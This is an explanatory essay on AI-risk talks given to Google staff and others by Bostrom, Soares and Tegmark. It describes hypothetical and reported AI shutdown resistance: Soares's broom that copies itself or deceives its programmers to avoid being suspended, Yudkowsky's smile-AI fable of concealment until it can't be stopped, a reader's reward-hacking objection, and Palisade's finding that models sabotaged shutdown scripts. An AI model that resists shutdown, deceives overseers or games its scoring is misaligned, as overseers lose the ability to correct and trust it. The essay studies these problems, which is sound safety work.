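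Bostrom seems to have given lay audiences more general background. We Make Money Not Art's *Age of Wonder* has a blogger's notes on his "Superintelligence" keynote at an arts festival in Eindhoven, which cover the pace of innovation and hazardous technologies in general as well as AI. The notes reflect what interested the blogger, so they are weak evidence of how Bostrom divided his time. Still, he was evidently able to vary the talk, though he mostly kept it the same on his book tour.

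### Whom Bostrom wrote the book for

Bostrom told Fitch that he "didn't really have a target audience in mind" when he wrote *Superintelligence*. He imagined an earlier version of himself and asked what that person would have found useful. This helps explain why the same summary could work for audiences at Harvard, a Chicago science council and Google. But he said this after the book had become a bestseller, and authors can remember their intentions as clearer than they were.

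He also told Fitch that he had three aims. He wanted more people to take seriously the idea that success in AI could be the most important event in history and a threat to humanity's existence. He wanted to break the control problem into pieces that researchers could work on. He also wanted to give people a more realistic picture of the long-term future so that they could set better priorities. By the time of the interview, he thought he had achieved the first aim and that the field needed able researchers more than further alarm.

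Google's engineers mattered most to the second aim, since some of them had the skills to work on those pieces. Bostrom came to think that AI developers and safety researchers had to be on the same side, and ideally become one community. He feared that developers who felt vilified might band together and deny there was any risk, to avoid giving ammunition to "the fear-mongers", which would make dialogue impossible. He said that this had not happened, although several AI researchers had criticised the book in public.

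Parts of the book are less diplomatic. In its first chapter, Bostrom writes that most of the pioneers of AI gave the possible dangers of their work no lip service, "let alone serious thought", which he finds astonishing even by the low standards of the period.

### Kurzweil's question and his disagreement with Bostrom

The listener who found the lectures so alike thought the question periods were more interesting, because they showed how people react to the subject. Questions start at 51:38 in the Oxford lecture and at about 53:37 in the Berkeley one. The Oxford audio on the university's podcast site lasts just under 72 minutes, which leaves about twenty minutes for questions. The listener noted only when each question period begins, not what anyone asked, so it's impossible to tell from the notes whether Google's staff worried more than the other audiences about, say, timing or their own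 company's duties.

The video includes Kurzweil's question, and both he and Bostrom have set out their views at length elsewhere. They disagree first about evidence. Kurzweil based his forecasts on exponential trends in technology, especially in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom names him as one of the writers who popularised the singularity, but then avoids the word because it has acquired too many meanings and has come to suggest a "techno-utopian" faith. He told Fitch that he seldom uses "exponential" either, because people now say it when they only mean "fast".

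Kurzweil and Bostrom also expect different relations between people and machines. Kurzweil predicts in his book that people will merge with their technology, so the most intelligent beings of the future would be descended from us and partly made of us. A hostile superintelligence would be less likely in that future. Bostrom doubts in his book that brain implants will make healthy people much more intelligent any time soon, and expects AI to reach superintelligence without them. He too wants a superintelligence that is "an extension of the human will", as he told Fitch, but thinks designers would have to achieve this deliberately.

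Kurzweil finds past technologies much more reassuring than Bostrom does. In the Council on Foreign Relations conversation, Kurzweil's model was the Asilomar guidelines, which restrain researchers. The problem Bostrom describes would remain even if every researcher obeyed them, because a system might not do what careful and well-meaning people had built it to do. Bostrom told Fitch that humanity had never developed a similar technology that could offer reassurance. Nuclear weapons were dangerous mainly because someone might use them on purpose, and the technology itself was fairly simple to control. The closest comparison he could find was the rise of *Homo sapiens*, which had gone badly for the Neanderthals.

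Kurzweil and Bostrom both think the rewards could be enormous. Kurzweil sees this as a moral reason to press on, while Bostrom, who described the future to Fitch as a "huge prize that is ours to lose", sees it as a reason to take every precaution. If civilisation could last for millions of years, a decade's delay would be a very small loss compared with losing that whole future to a failed takeoff.

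## Nate Soares's alignment lecture for Google programmers

Nate Soares spoke at Google between two and three years after Bostrom and presented AI risk as a programming problem. He was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had hosted Bostrom's Berkeley lecture, and he had programming experience himself. He had worked at Microsoft and Google, according to the publisher's biography *Nate Soares* from Hachette Book Group. He had no book to promote, since the one he wrote with his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't come out until 2025. He left out the economic history and expert surveys that Bostrom had used, and built much of the talk around a broom in a Disney film.

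### The date and the text

Soares wrote only that he had given the talk "recently". The text was online by 18 April 2017, and Future of Life Institute's *MIRI’s May 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked to the video. Soares probably visited Google after 14 October 2016, when Yudkowsky gave a talk at New York University titled *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (2016). Soares's undated slides of the same title share the Google talk's outline, and in them he credits an earlier talk by Yudkowsky. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) includes the text among the year's explanatory writing but has no Google visit among its speaking events. This weakly suggests that the visit was in late 2016, though the list may be incomplete.

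Neither Soares nor MIRI named a speaker series for the talk. It may have been part of Talks at Google or TechTalks, or a single team may have invited him.

The main written record of the lecture is *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), which Soares calls a "modified transcript". It is a good guide to his argument and its order, but not to his exact words, his tone or the time he gave to each point. He presumably wrote the eleven footnotes afterwards.

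The wording also seems to have changed after publication. In the April 2017 copy, Soares imagines a box that can find an input to make any mathematical function extremely large. He writes that he could use it to cause a random catastrophe but would not know how to do any good with it. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the version on MIRI's own site, has a narrower claim, that he would not know how to use the box to develop a new technology or advance a science without causing catastrophes. It also includes a footnote acknowledging that people could use such a box to mine bitcoin or prove theorems. The video is the better record of what Google's staff heard.

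### A broom that runs a program

Soares worries about an AI system that carries out the wrong objective very well. He first rejected a different fear, common among journalists, that a capable machine will develop a human hunger for power, or will find its orders foolish and rebel. He calls this confused. He argues that an AI system is its source code, and that the processor just keeps executing the next instruction. A program can rewrite its own code, including its objectives, but only because the original code led it to do so.

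He also joked about a news article that had printed a picture of the Terminator next to a quotation of him making fun of people who illustrate every story about AI that way.

Soares preferred a picture of Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, in which a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. He treats the spell as a program that works in three steps:

1. A scoring function gives 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.
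2. For each action the broom could take, the program predicts the expected score, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.
3. A search goes through the actions and picks one with a high expected score.

Mathematicians write *argmax* for the input that maximizes a function. Soares calls his third step "sorta-argmax" because a real program can't examine every action and has to choose the best one it can find with limited time and resources. He admits that accurate prediction and clever search are "basically the whole problem of AI", but we can ask what such a broom would do without knowing how to build them.

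In the film, the broom floods the workshop. Soares gives two reasons to expect something similar from a capable system running this program. Mickey's scoring function leaves out nearly everything else that matters to him:

| Outcome | Broom's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cauldron full | 1 | 1 |
| Cauldron empty | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop flooded | not counted | −10 |
| It's funny | not counted | +0.2 |
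| Someone gets killed | not counted | −1,000,000 |

A full cauldron in a flooded workshop scores 1 for the broom and 1 − 10 = −9 for Mickey, or −8.8 if he finds it funny. Mickey prefers an empty cauldron and a dry floor, which score 0, but the broom ranks the flooded workshop higher.

The other reason is that the broom maximizes its expected score. It gets no extra points for extra water, but it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

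Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, which gives it an expected score of 0.999. One more pail would raise its confidence to 99.95% and its expected score to 0.9995. The gain is only 0.0005, but the scoring function has no penalty for fetching more water, so the broom fetches the pail. Soares makes the same point on a slide with an inequality, in which a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron scores higher than a 99.9% chance.

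A penalty for effort would change the result. Suppose each trip carries a penalty of 0.0001 and each pail halves the remaining doubt. The first pail adds 0.0005, the next 0.00025 and the one after that 0.000125. A fourth would add 0.0000625, which is less than the penalty for the trip, so the broom stops after three.

This works for pails, but the penalty would have to cover everything the broom might do. If it covers only the broom's own trips, the broom can get a second broom to carry the water without penalty. Soares wanted a goal with limits on space, time, effort and how fully the system can achieve it, and the same limits on every part of the program. Even if the main goal is safe, a subprocess for minimising memory use could be as open-ended as the broom.

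An engineer could object that useful software rarely maximizes a single number. A search that stopped at the first plan with a 99% chance of success would not add the extra pail. Soares lists that idea in a footnote as an open research problem, "mild optimization", alongside work on avoiding absurd strategies and large side effects. His example shows that the simplest way of writing down a goal and a search doesn't limit how hard the system tries, and that someone has to work out how to add that limit, but it doesn't show that every capable system will flood the workshop.

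### The suspend button

In the film, Mickey tries to stop the broom with an axe, but the splinters turn into more brooms. Soares thinks this failure is realistic for a system that is good at modelling its surroundings. If the system predicts that a shutdown would leave the cauldron empty, preventing the shutdown raises its expected score. It might copy itself to the internet, or trick its programmers into thinking it is safer than it is.

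Soares claims that designers would have to plan deliberately for shutting such a system down, not that shutdown would be impossible. He also advises against relying on superior force, arguing that nobody should run code that would try to resist a shutdown, even if they are convinced the attempt would fail.

The natural fix is to include the button in the scoring function. Until someone presses it, the broom scores 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for an empty one. After that, it scores 1 if it has suspended itself and 0 otherwise.

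One difficulty is defining "suspended". A broom might meet the definition while leaving a subprocess to fill the cauldron, in case it was wrong about whether anyone had pressed the button. Even with a perfect definition, the broom would have an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose it has a 90% chance of filling the cauldron and a 99% chance of suspending itself successfully. Its expected utility is 0.90 if nobody presses the button and 0.99 if somebody does, so it gains 0.09 by getting a person to press it. If suspension were the harder task, it would gain by keeping people away from the button.

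Soares wants a way of combining the normal goal and the suspend goal that meets three conditions:

1. An operator can switch from one goal to the other, for example by pressing a button.
2. The system has no incentive to control which goal is active.
3. If its normal work might accidentally damage the operator's ability to switch, the system has an incentive to prevent that.

He writes that nobody had found a way to meet all three at once. One attempt adds a correction, θ, to the score for suspension, so that the broom expects the same whether or not anyone presses the button:

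θ = best expected score from the normal goal − best expected score from the suspend goal

With the same figures, θ is 0.90 − 0.99 = −0.09. The broom now expects 0.90 either way, and the incentive to manipulate people disappears. But so does any reason to keep the button working. Suppose a software update breaks the button and cuts the chance of a successful suspension to 10%. The correction then rises to make up the difference:

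| Scoring rule | Expected score, button not pressed | Expected score, button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| With correction | 0.90 | 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90 |
| With correction, after the update breaks the button | 0.90 | 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 |

The broom loses nothing if the button breaks. Soares says the corrected rule is equivalent to telling the broom that nobody will ever press the button. The broom won't tamper with the button on purpose, but it will approve an update that deletes the button's code as dead code, or build helpers that ignore the button. If the deletion frees a little memory that helps the broom fill the cauldron, it has a reason to approve the update.

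According to *AI Alignment*, MIRI's abridged transcript of the lecture that inspired this one, Yudkowsky had described two further attempts. One looks for a policy that is the best choice given how likely the button is to be pressed under that same policy, but often no such policy exists. An amended version has solutions, but they are odd. Stuart Russell later proposed a different approach, in which the machine is uncertain about what people want.

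The example is valuable because it is small. Bostrom had argued in general terms that a superintelligence would have reason to resist correction. Soares gave programmers a specification of a few lines that they could try to satisfy themselves, and showed how a sensible first attempt and a cleverer repair both fail. The problem concerns systems that choose actions by expected score, so its relevance to any real system depends on how closely that system fits this description.

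### Learning values, and the comparison with evolution

People could not write out everything they value, so Soares expects future systems to learn it. He compares this with computer vision, where programmers failed to specify by hand what a cat looks like but built systems that learn to recognise one. He uses *V* for what people intend and *U* for the goal the system ends up with. The task is to ensure that *U* matches *V* and that the system's search works towards *U*.

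Like Bostrom, Soares accepts that a very intelligent system might understand ordinary instructions, including the unstated parts, but he doesn't expect understanding alone to give it the right objective.

Soares also argues that a system with false beliefs about the world will tend to score badly, so it has an incentive to correct them. A system with a slightly wrong goal can score very well by its own measure, so it has no incentive to correct the goal. False beliefs also limit the damage a system can do because they make its plans fail, while a wrong goal leaves its abilities intact.

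His main evidence that *U* and *V* could differ is human evolution. Natural selection shaped brains for a single result, passing on genes. But the people it produced value love, justice, beauty, good food and many other things for their own sake, because these went along with survival and reproduction on the ancestral savanna. When birth control became available, they used it. Soares expects something similar from gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, which gradually adjusts a system's internal numbers to improve its results. A system trained as a black box might have a goal that closely matches its engineers' goal in training but diverges sharply in new situations, or once the system has many more options.

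Natural selection couldn't inspect a brain, notice that it had the wrong goal and change the training, but engineers can at least try. Soares thought this was the most important part of the work. He wanted designs that let people "crack open the hood" and check which goal a system is pursuing, and he didn't believe existing transparency research addressed that problem. The comparison with evolution therefore supports a warning against training systems without understanding them, but because evolution is a single case, it gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong.

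### Four propositions and three kinds of engineering

Soares then sets out why he thinks the work matters. His slides and his published text list the same four propositions, with some differences in strength:

| Proposition | Slides | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | In theory, people can build an AI system to pursue almost any objective | A system's objective doesn't reveal how capable it is, and its capability doesn't reveal its objective |
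| Instrumental convergence | Most objectives imply survival and gaining resources as subgoals | Strongly optimised objectives tend to lead to strategies that bring the system into conflict with people |
| Capability gain | There are potential ways for AI systems to gain greatly in power | Large and rapid gains are likely |
| Alignment difficulty | At least one part of the task is a deep, hard technical problem | Aligning advanced AI looks difficult |

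The difference is greatest for capability gain, which is a possibility on the slide but a likelihood in the text. Soares also summarises orthogonality as meaning that AI systems "won't naturally end up sharing our objectives", which is a stronger claim than the thesis itself. To get from the thesis to this claim, he needs the comparison with evolution or something like it.

Soares illustrates instrumental convergence with an example from Russell, in which a robot on its way to fetch milk takes the safer of two paths because it can't fetch the milk if it's dead.

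As an example of rapid gains, he says Google could buy a promising AI start-up and "throw huge numbers of GPUs at them" (GPUs are the chips that train AI). Problems that had looked a decade away would then need solutions within a year. He also says human research is limited because scientists take many years to train and can pass on their knowledge only slowly. Research might go much faster if people could train a new mind to do cutting-edge science in ten minutes and such minds could trade experience almost instantly.

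His case for difficulty starts with his own experience of working on the problems, which he admits is his main reason. He then compares alignment with three kinds of engineering:

- Rockets explode far more often than aeroplanes crash, although both depend on materials and aerodynamics. A rocket is under much greater stress, so small faults do more damage. Soares expects the same of AI once a system can model its operators and see that its own actions affect what they believe, because deception then becomes possible.
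- A space probe can receive software updates, but only while its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs updates all work. NASA has had three teams write the same software independently and let the three versions vote. Soares notes that nobody takes that much care over a new version of WhatsApp.
- Computer security has to withstand intelligent attackers, who may combine a dozen harmless flaws into one serious one. An AI system's search could find similarly unlikely routes without any hostility, because extreme cases often have the highest scores.

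Soares supports the comparison with security by citing an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a search program to evolve an oscillating electronic circuit. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio instead of using the chip's capacitor. The radio picked up the oscillating signal from the test equipment and played it back. The program was simple, but it found a solution that Bird and Layzell had never imagined.

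The comparison with a probe is strongest if an AI's ability jumps, as in the start-up example, because engineers would then have to get some parts right the first time. Soares said the future of civilisation might depend on writing "code that works correctly on the first deploy".

### The Stanford lecture and what changed for Google

Soares acknowledged that his lecture drew on *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford University on 5 May 2016 in the Symbolic Systems Distinguished Speaker series. The cauldron, the suspend button and its formulas, the rockets, the probes and the comparison with security all come from that talk. Yudkowsky's slide deck for it, *AI Alignment* (2016), opens with the same quotation from Russell as Soares's lecture.

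Yudkowsky had already made the points in Soares's lecture that seem written for Google. He had imagined Google buying an AI company and running its code on 100,000 GPUs, and had reassured his audience that AI developers are not "cackling villains". Soares's only explicit use of Google as an example is therefore weak evidence that he tailored the lecture, although employees who remembered Google's purchase of DeepMind may have heard the example differently from Stanford students.

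Soares cut much of Yudkowsky's material, including the opening argument that any agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had a scoring function. Yudkowsky had illustrated it with someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will spend a lot of money on taxis going in circles. He had also shown how a person whose choices between gambles are inconsistent could lose money a penny at a time. Soares just gave the broom a scoring function, which programmers would probably accept without the argument.

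Soares also left out a long passage from Yudkowsky's Stanford talk about penalizing the robot for its impact on the world. Yudkowsky asked the audience to spend 15 seconds thinking about what might go wrong, then offered his own answers. A robot that cured cancer might make sure the patient still died, to keep the death statistics unchanged. If the weather is chaotic, so that any action scrambles it, the robot might as well rearrange the atmosphere. It might also deceive people into thinking it had done nothing.

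Soares also omits Yudkowsky's fable about an AI that programmers build to produce smiles. At first it makes people happy. After an upgrade it proposes injecting them with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. A later version looks for ways to make brains produce their own opiates, realises that the programmers would object and keeps its behaviour reassuring until they can no longer stop it. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that patches fail as a system gets smarter, because the system's search finds the nearest option that the patch doesn't cover. Soares makes a similar point about training, but more drily and without the drug example.

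Yudkowsky's New York University talk is a closer comparison than the Stanford lecture, however. Soares's slides share its title, and Yudkowsky called it a shorter version of the Stanford lecture. He gave it at a conference on the ethics of AI. Some or all of the cuts may therefore have been made for that talk and have nothing to do with Google.

Soares's additions are slightly better evidence that he adapted the talk to his audience. His examples of WhatsApp and of evolution and birth control don't appear in the abridged transcript of Yudkowsky's Stanford talk. Soares says that "most programmers intuitively understand" orthogonality, since anyone could write a search that never gets bored with filling a cauldron. He also talks about source code, subprocesses, dead code and deployment. This language suits programmers very well, but Yudkowsky had used similar language at Stanford, where he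 said that nobody could write the Python program for a friendly AI even with unlimited computing power.

Soares also missed an easy opportunity to mention Google's own Peter Norvig. He discusses Isaac Asimov, and Yudkowsky had quoted a remark by Norvig about Asimov's laws of robotics.

MIRI treated the lecture as suitable for a general audience. Its May 2017 newsletter called the lecture "probably the best general introduction" to its alignment work, and the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) directed potential donors to it. This evidence suggests that Soares tailored the tone and a few examples but kept the same argument.

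Soares was friendly towards the company, accusing nobody at Google of recklessness and not asking the staff to slow down. He argued that even well-meaning developers could not yet direct a general AI safely, so it was premature to worry about who would build it first. "Good intentions aren't sneezed into computer programs by kind-hearted programmers," he wrote. He ended by inviting the audience to try the problems themselves, and recommended a paper on AI safety whose authors included researchers at Google Brain, one of the company's AI teams.

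### Questions and objections

Soares's last slide invites questions and gives an email address. His published text ends before that point, so it includes no questions from Google's employees. MIRI did release a nearly complete transcript of the Stanford lecture, including the questions.

Soares also posted his text on a discussion forum, where readers raised two objections. Their objections are evidence of how well the argument withstood criticism, but not of what Google's staff thought.

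One reader asked how Soares could set consciousness aside, since a future in which AI systems gradually replace humans might not be a nightmare if those systems are conscious and matter morally as people do. A defender of MIRI's position replied that consciousness matters but is a separate question from intelligence. The defender argued that a system that shared human values would also look after conscious machines, because people care about the welfare of minds in general, whereas explaining consciousness would not make any machine behave well.

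The reader still objected that a world with many conscious but unaligned AIs might be wonderful, and that an attempt to put one aligned system in charge might go terribly wrong. The defender answered that such a world could multiply suffering as easily as happiness, and that MIRI favoured building the least powerful system that would end the immediate danger rather than taking over the world. This reply is persuasive about research priorities, but it doesn't settle whether replacing humanity would be a catastrophe, which depends on a moral question that Soares's lecture leaves open.

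The other objection was that the broom might learn to be overconfident, because the size of the correction that makes it indifferent to its button depends on how well it expects to do at filling the cauldron. With the earlier figures, a broom that honestly expects 0.90 from its normal goal gets 0.90 when someone suspends it. If it convinced itself that success was certain, θ would rise to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and suspension would be worth 1. The reader called this an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Nobody in the thread answered the objection.

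The worry is justified if the broom can influence the estimate used to set the correction. Designers could prevent this by calculating θ separately and fixing it in advance. But they would then need their own accurate estimate, and the broom would still have no reason to protect the button.

### What has dated

The statement that an AI system is its source code describes current systems poorly. Engineers still write the code that trains and runs a language model, but the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set by training. Such a model also doesn't normally use an explicit scoring function like the broom's before it acts. Soares's remarks on gradient descent and black boxes describe current systems much better.

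Researchers can now also test the suspend button problem. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that several leading language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script to finish simple tasks, and that some did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. How often this happened varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. When researchers at Google DeepMind examined an early version of the test, the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Some of these models may therefore have been confused about which instruction to follow. That is a different fault from the broom's, but an operator who needed to stop the system would face the same difficulty.

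## Max Tegmark at Google in 2017

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, spoke at Google's headquarters in 2017 while promoting *Life 3.0*, his book about the future of AI. He was president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit he had co-founded to steer powerful technologies away from catastrophe. Kumar (2017) reported in *FLI September, 2017 Newsletter* on 15 October that Tegmark had given talks on the American west coast, "including at Microsoft and Google headquarters".

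Talks at Google has a video of Tegmark discussing the book, but Kumar doesn't mention a recording, a host or an exact date, so the video may come from a different visit. The written record doesn't include his words at Google or the employees' questions, so it doesn't show whether he tailored the talk. It does include the argument he was making to other audiences that season.

Tegmark probably visited Google's headquarters in late September. According to Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center*, the book came out on 29 August and the author tour included Seattle and San Francisco, the cities nearest to Microsoft and Google. Commonwealth Club's *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) advertised his public event in San Francisco for 26 September. He had also spoken to Google staff about an earlier book. Rocket Reviews' *Max Tegmark* describes that talk, which was held at the company's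 office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and was about the ultimate nature of reality.

Two records, one from about a month before the visit and one from about a month after, can be compared with the Google talk. Davey (2017), in *Transcript*, published Tegmark's interview with Ariel Conn of FLI on the day the book came out. On 29 October he gave a public lecture in Cambridge, England, listed in University of Cambridge's *Life 3.0* (2017). The lecture abstract repeats his first answer to Conn almost word for word: people talk about AI's effect on jobs and weapons, but few scientists talk seriously about "the elephant in the room", what happens once machines outsmart people at everything. He evidently had a standard way of introducing the subject. The University of Cambridge recording of the lecture lasts 75 minutes, but the abstract is the only written source on it.

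### Three stages of life

Tegmark classifies life by how much of itself it can redesign. "Hardware" is his term for the body, and "software" is his term for the knowledge and skills that control it.

| Stage | Hardware | Software | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life 1.0 | Evolves | Evolves | Bacteria |
| Life 2.0 | Evolves | Learns and redesigns | People |
| Life 3.0 | Redesigns | Learns and redesigns | Future AI |

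A bacterium that swims towards sugar is following instructions in its DNA, which change only through mutation and selection over generations. A person can learn Japanese in a few years but can't decide to grow a larger brain. A machine at the third stage could learn new skills and also upgrade its own hardware.

The scheme depends on a broad definition of life. According to a reader's notes on *Life 3.0* at sive.rs, Tegmark defines life as a process that can "retain its complexity and replicate", a definition that doesn't require cells.

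This classification can't show that the third stage will arrive or that anyone should welcome it. Listing bacteria, people and machines in order may make advanced AI seem like the natural next step in evolution. Tegmark attributes that view to a group he calls the digital utopians, but he doesn't share their confidence that the outcome is practically guaranteed to be good.

### Intelligence as information processing

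Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". He told Conn that, as a physicist, he sees it as a kind of information processing that elementary particles perform by moving around. Intelligence depends on the pattern of movement, so the same processing could run on neurons or on silicon. Philosophers call this substrate independence. In a TED talk transcribed by Amara, he called the opposite view "carbon-chauvinism", the belief that only things made of meat can be smart.

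Tegmark concludes that no law of physics prevents people from building machines more intelligent than themselves in every way. This is a good answer to someone who thinks human intelligence needs a special ingredient, because the brain is a physical system. But we can infer very little from it about how hard such machines are to build, since the laws of physics also allow a city on the Moon. To show that the matter is urgent, Tegmark needs evidence about progress in AI.

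Douglas Hofstadter told Google's engineers in 2014 that he was terrified of finding out that the mind was simple enough to copy. Tegmark found a similar idea encouraging. He reasoned that if everything he loves about civilisation is a product of intelligence, more intelligence could help end poverty and disease.

Tegmark separates intelligence from consciousness, which he calls a "complete red herring" for anyone worried about what a machine might do to them. A person running from a heat-seeking missile doesn't care whether the missile feels anything. He cares about consciousness for other reasons. An owner might feel guilty about switching off a helper robot that has experiences, or about giving it boring chores. He also thinks the universe would be "a giant waste of space" if machines eventually replaced people and carried on their values without experiencing anything.

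A reader of Nate Soares's lecture had asked whether it would be so bad if conscious machines replaced humans. Tegmark leaves open the possibility that it would not, so he wants researchers to work out what makes a system conscious before anyone builds a superintelligence. He believes experiments could help them do this.

### How soon, and how sure

Tegmark told Conn that leading AI researchers disagree completely about when superhuman AI will arrive, if ever, and about what will happen then. At an FLI conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, the median guess was that human-level AI was some decades away, although some people thought it would take centuries. Tegmark considered it plausible within decades. Even a hundred years, he said, would be no longer than the period over which people already discuss the effects of climate change.

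If someone put the chance of human-level AI at only 1%, Tegmark would reply that a house fire is less likely than that and people still buy insurance. The comparison supports precautions that are small relative to the possible loss, such as research, but justifying a halt to AI development would take a stronger argument. It is also imperfect because insurance pays for a new house after a fire, while safety research has to work before the disaster.

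His other reason for starting early is that the research may be slow. If people need an answer in thirty years and it takes thirty years to find, they have to begin now. He didn't want them to start "the night before some guys on Red Bull switch something on".

In the TED talk, Tegmark illustrated the pace of progress with robots that once couldn't walk and now did backflips, and programs that once couldn't recognise faces and now generated fake ones. He also cited AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that mastered the board game Go. DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017, so he can't have used this example in a talk at Google that September. Because he praised DeepMind's work to a general audience, similar praise at Google would be weak evidence that he had adapted his talk.

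### Competence rather than malice

*FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) quotes a passage from the book in which Tegmark writes, "The real risk with AGI isn't malice but competence." Bostrom had made the same point at Google three years earlier.

Tegmark divided the problem into three parts for Conn. A machine has to learn people's goals, adopt them, and keep them as it gets smarter. Parents know that the first two are hard enough with children. He illustrated the third with Lego, which children love for a few years and then lose interest in. He feared that machines might start out excited about helping people and later lose interest in the same way.

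Soares's broom would keep its goal because it has a reason to protect its scoring rule: a future version with a different rule would probably fill fewer cauldrons. Tegmark's worry applies better to systems whose goals are not written down in one place and could shift as the system learns. An engineer would need to know which kind of system was under discussion, because the broom's goal is too fixed and the other kind's goals are not fixed enough.

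Tegmark also asked whether the machine should have the goals of Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or the terrorist group ISIS, and said that "tech nerds like myself" shouldn't decide alone whose goals it gets.

Tegmark also worried about malicious people. He said that giving a society technology too powerful for its wisdom is like giving a box of hand grenades to a daycare centre. There have always been people who wanted to kill as many others as possible, but in the Stone Age they had only rocks and sticks. Autonomous weapons could cut the cost of mass destruction from billions of dollars to thousands or hundreds. Even a perfectly aligned system would be a disaster if it obeyed such a person, so Tegmark also wanted safeguards against misuse.

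Tegmark said people managed earlier technologies by learning from mistakes, inventing fire and then the fire extinguisher, and cars and then the seat belt. He called this "a terrible strategy" for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and superhuman AI, for much the same reason that Soares wanted code to work on its first deploy.

Tegmark said engineers could straight away build in what he called "baby ethics", rules based on values that nearly everyone shares. His most practical example was aeroplanes. The planes hijacked on 11 September 2001 had computers on board, but nobody had given them a rule against flying into buildings. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, killed everyone on his flight by setting the autopilot to descend into the Alps. Tegmark said a few lines of code could stop an autopilot from flying lower than the mountains in its own map.

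The rule fits the Germanwings crash well, because Lubitz used the autopilot. The September 11 hijackers flew the final approaches by hand, so the computer would have had to overrule whoever was at the controls. Even baby ethics therefore requires deciding when a machine should stop obeying people. Letting a computer overrule a pilot is far more dangerous than letting it reject an autopilot command. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts, and both planes crashed.

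### What Tegmark asked people to do

Tegmark ended the interview with requests for different groups of listeners. He encouraged AI researchers to learn about the technical problems of making systems trustworthy and to spend some time on them. He wanted people with money to donate to non-profits that fund safety research, and politicians to make such research a normal part of computer science funding. He said nearly all the money was going into making AI more powerful. He asked everyone else to talk about the future they wanted.

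Tegmark had a stake in the second request, since he named FLI as one of the possible recipients. The institute did pass money on to researchers, though. It had already run one round of safety grants, and *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) announced another.

Tegmark argued that work on today's faults also helps with the long-term problem. He said nobody could hope to build a trustworthy superintelligence without first building a laptop that doesn't crash. Near-term projects also train researchers for the harder problems. This argument would suit engineers who preferred to fix existing faults, but reliable software is only part of the answer, since the broom in Soares's example went wrong without having any bugs.

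His remarks on wealth would have sounded different at Google. He told Conn that if machines did every job, a fair share of the proceeds would give everyone "a free vacation for the rest of their life", but if he owned all the AI and shared nothing, people would starve. He named no company. The book's opening story is closer to Google's situation, with a secretive team inside a technology company building an AI called Prometheus that takes over the world.

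### Hope, and whom it was for

Tegmark called his attitude "mindful optimism", a phrase he credited to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. He thought a great future was possible if people planned and worked for it, unlike tomorrow's sunrise, which will happen whatever they do. The book describes twelve possible outcomes, from a "libertarian utopia" to a "conqueror" AI that destroys humanity, so that readers can decide what to aim for. Conn said the scenarios sounded nice until she got to the pitfalls.

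This tone was arguably useful at a company. Hope gives engineers something to work towards, and Tegmark needed AI developers as allies. Some at Google already were. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had joined an Asilomar panel on superintelligence, and in August 2017 he and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. The Asilomar conference had also produced 23 principles for AI, including one that competing teams should cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. If Tegmark wanted Google to do that, he had good reason not to start with an accusation. Bostrom too had wanted to avoid making developers feel vilified.

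But the hopeful tone predated the tour. Tegmark told Conn that he had tried to write "the whole book in this optimistic spirit", and his reasons didn't mention companies. He said that films dwell on disaster because fear sells. If a student came to him for career advice and could imagine only cancer and a tractor accident, he would think that a terrible way to plan a life, and he thought the same of a society. So he chose the optimism deliberately, for readers in general, though he might still have emphasized it more in Mountain View than elsewhere.

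The University of Cambridge printed the book's endorsements with the lecture abstract. They came from people who disagreed about the danger. Bostrom praised Tegmark for letting readers form their own opinions. Ray Kurzweil, who had by then worked at Google for nearly five years, called the book a guide to creating a benevolent civilisation "as we merge our biological thinking with an even greater intelligence".

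## Stuart Russell's case to AI developers, 2019 to 2021

Stuart Russell had more authority among AI developers than Bostrom, Soares or Tegmark. He is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the field's main textbook with Peter Norvig of Google. In *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, he argues that AI researchers have been working from the wrong definition of AI.

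We found no recording of Russell presenting the book at Google or Microsoft Research, so this account of his argument relies on slides, interviews and lecture abstracts meant for other audiences, and on the technical papers behind the book.

### Where Russell spoke

Goldman Sachs, a bank, runs the only company speaker series that clearly hosted Russell. It published two of his remarks but no transcript or staff questions. In one, he said that speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation had become nearly as good as people within a few years, which raised the prospect of solving the field's remaining problems. In the other, about conflicts between people's interests, he said, "We can't all be ruler of the universe even if we want to." The bank chose these remarks for its website, so they don't show how much of his technical proposal the staff heard.

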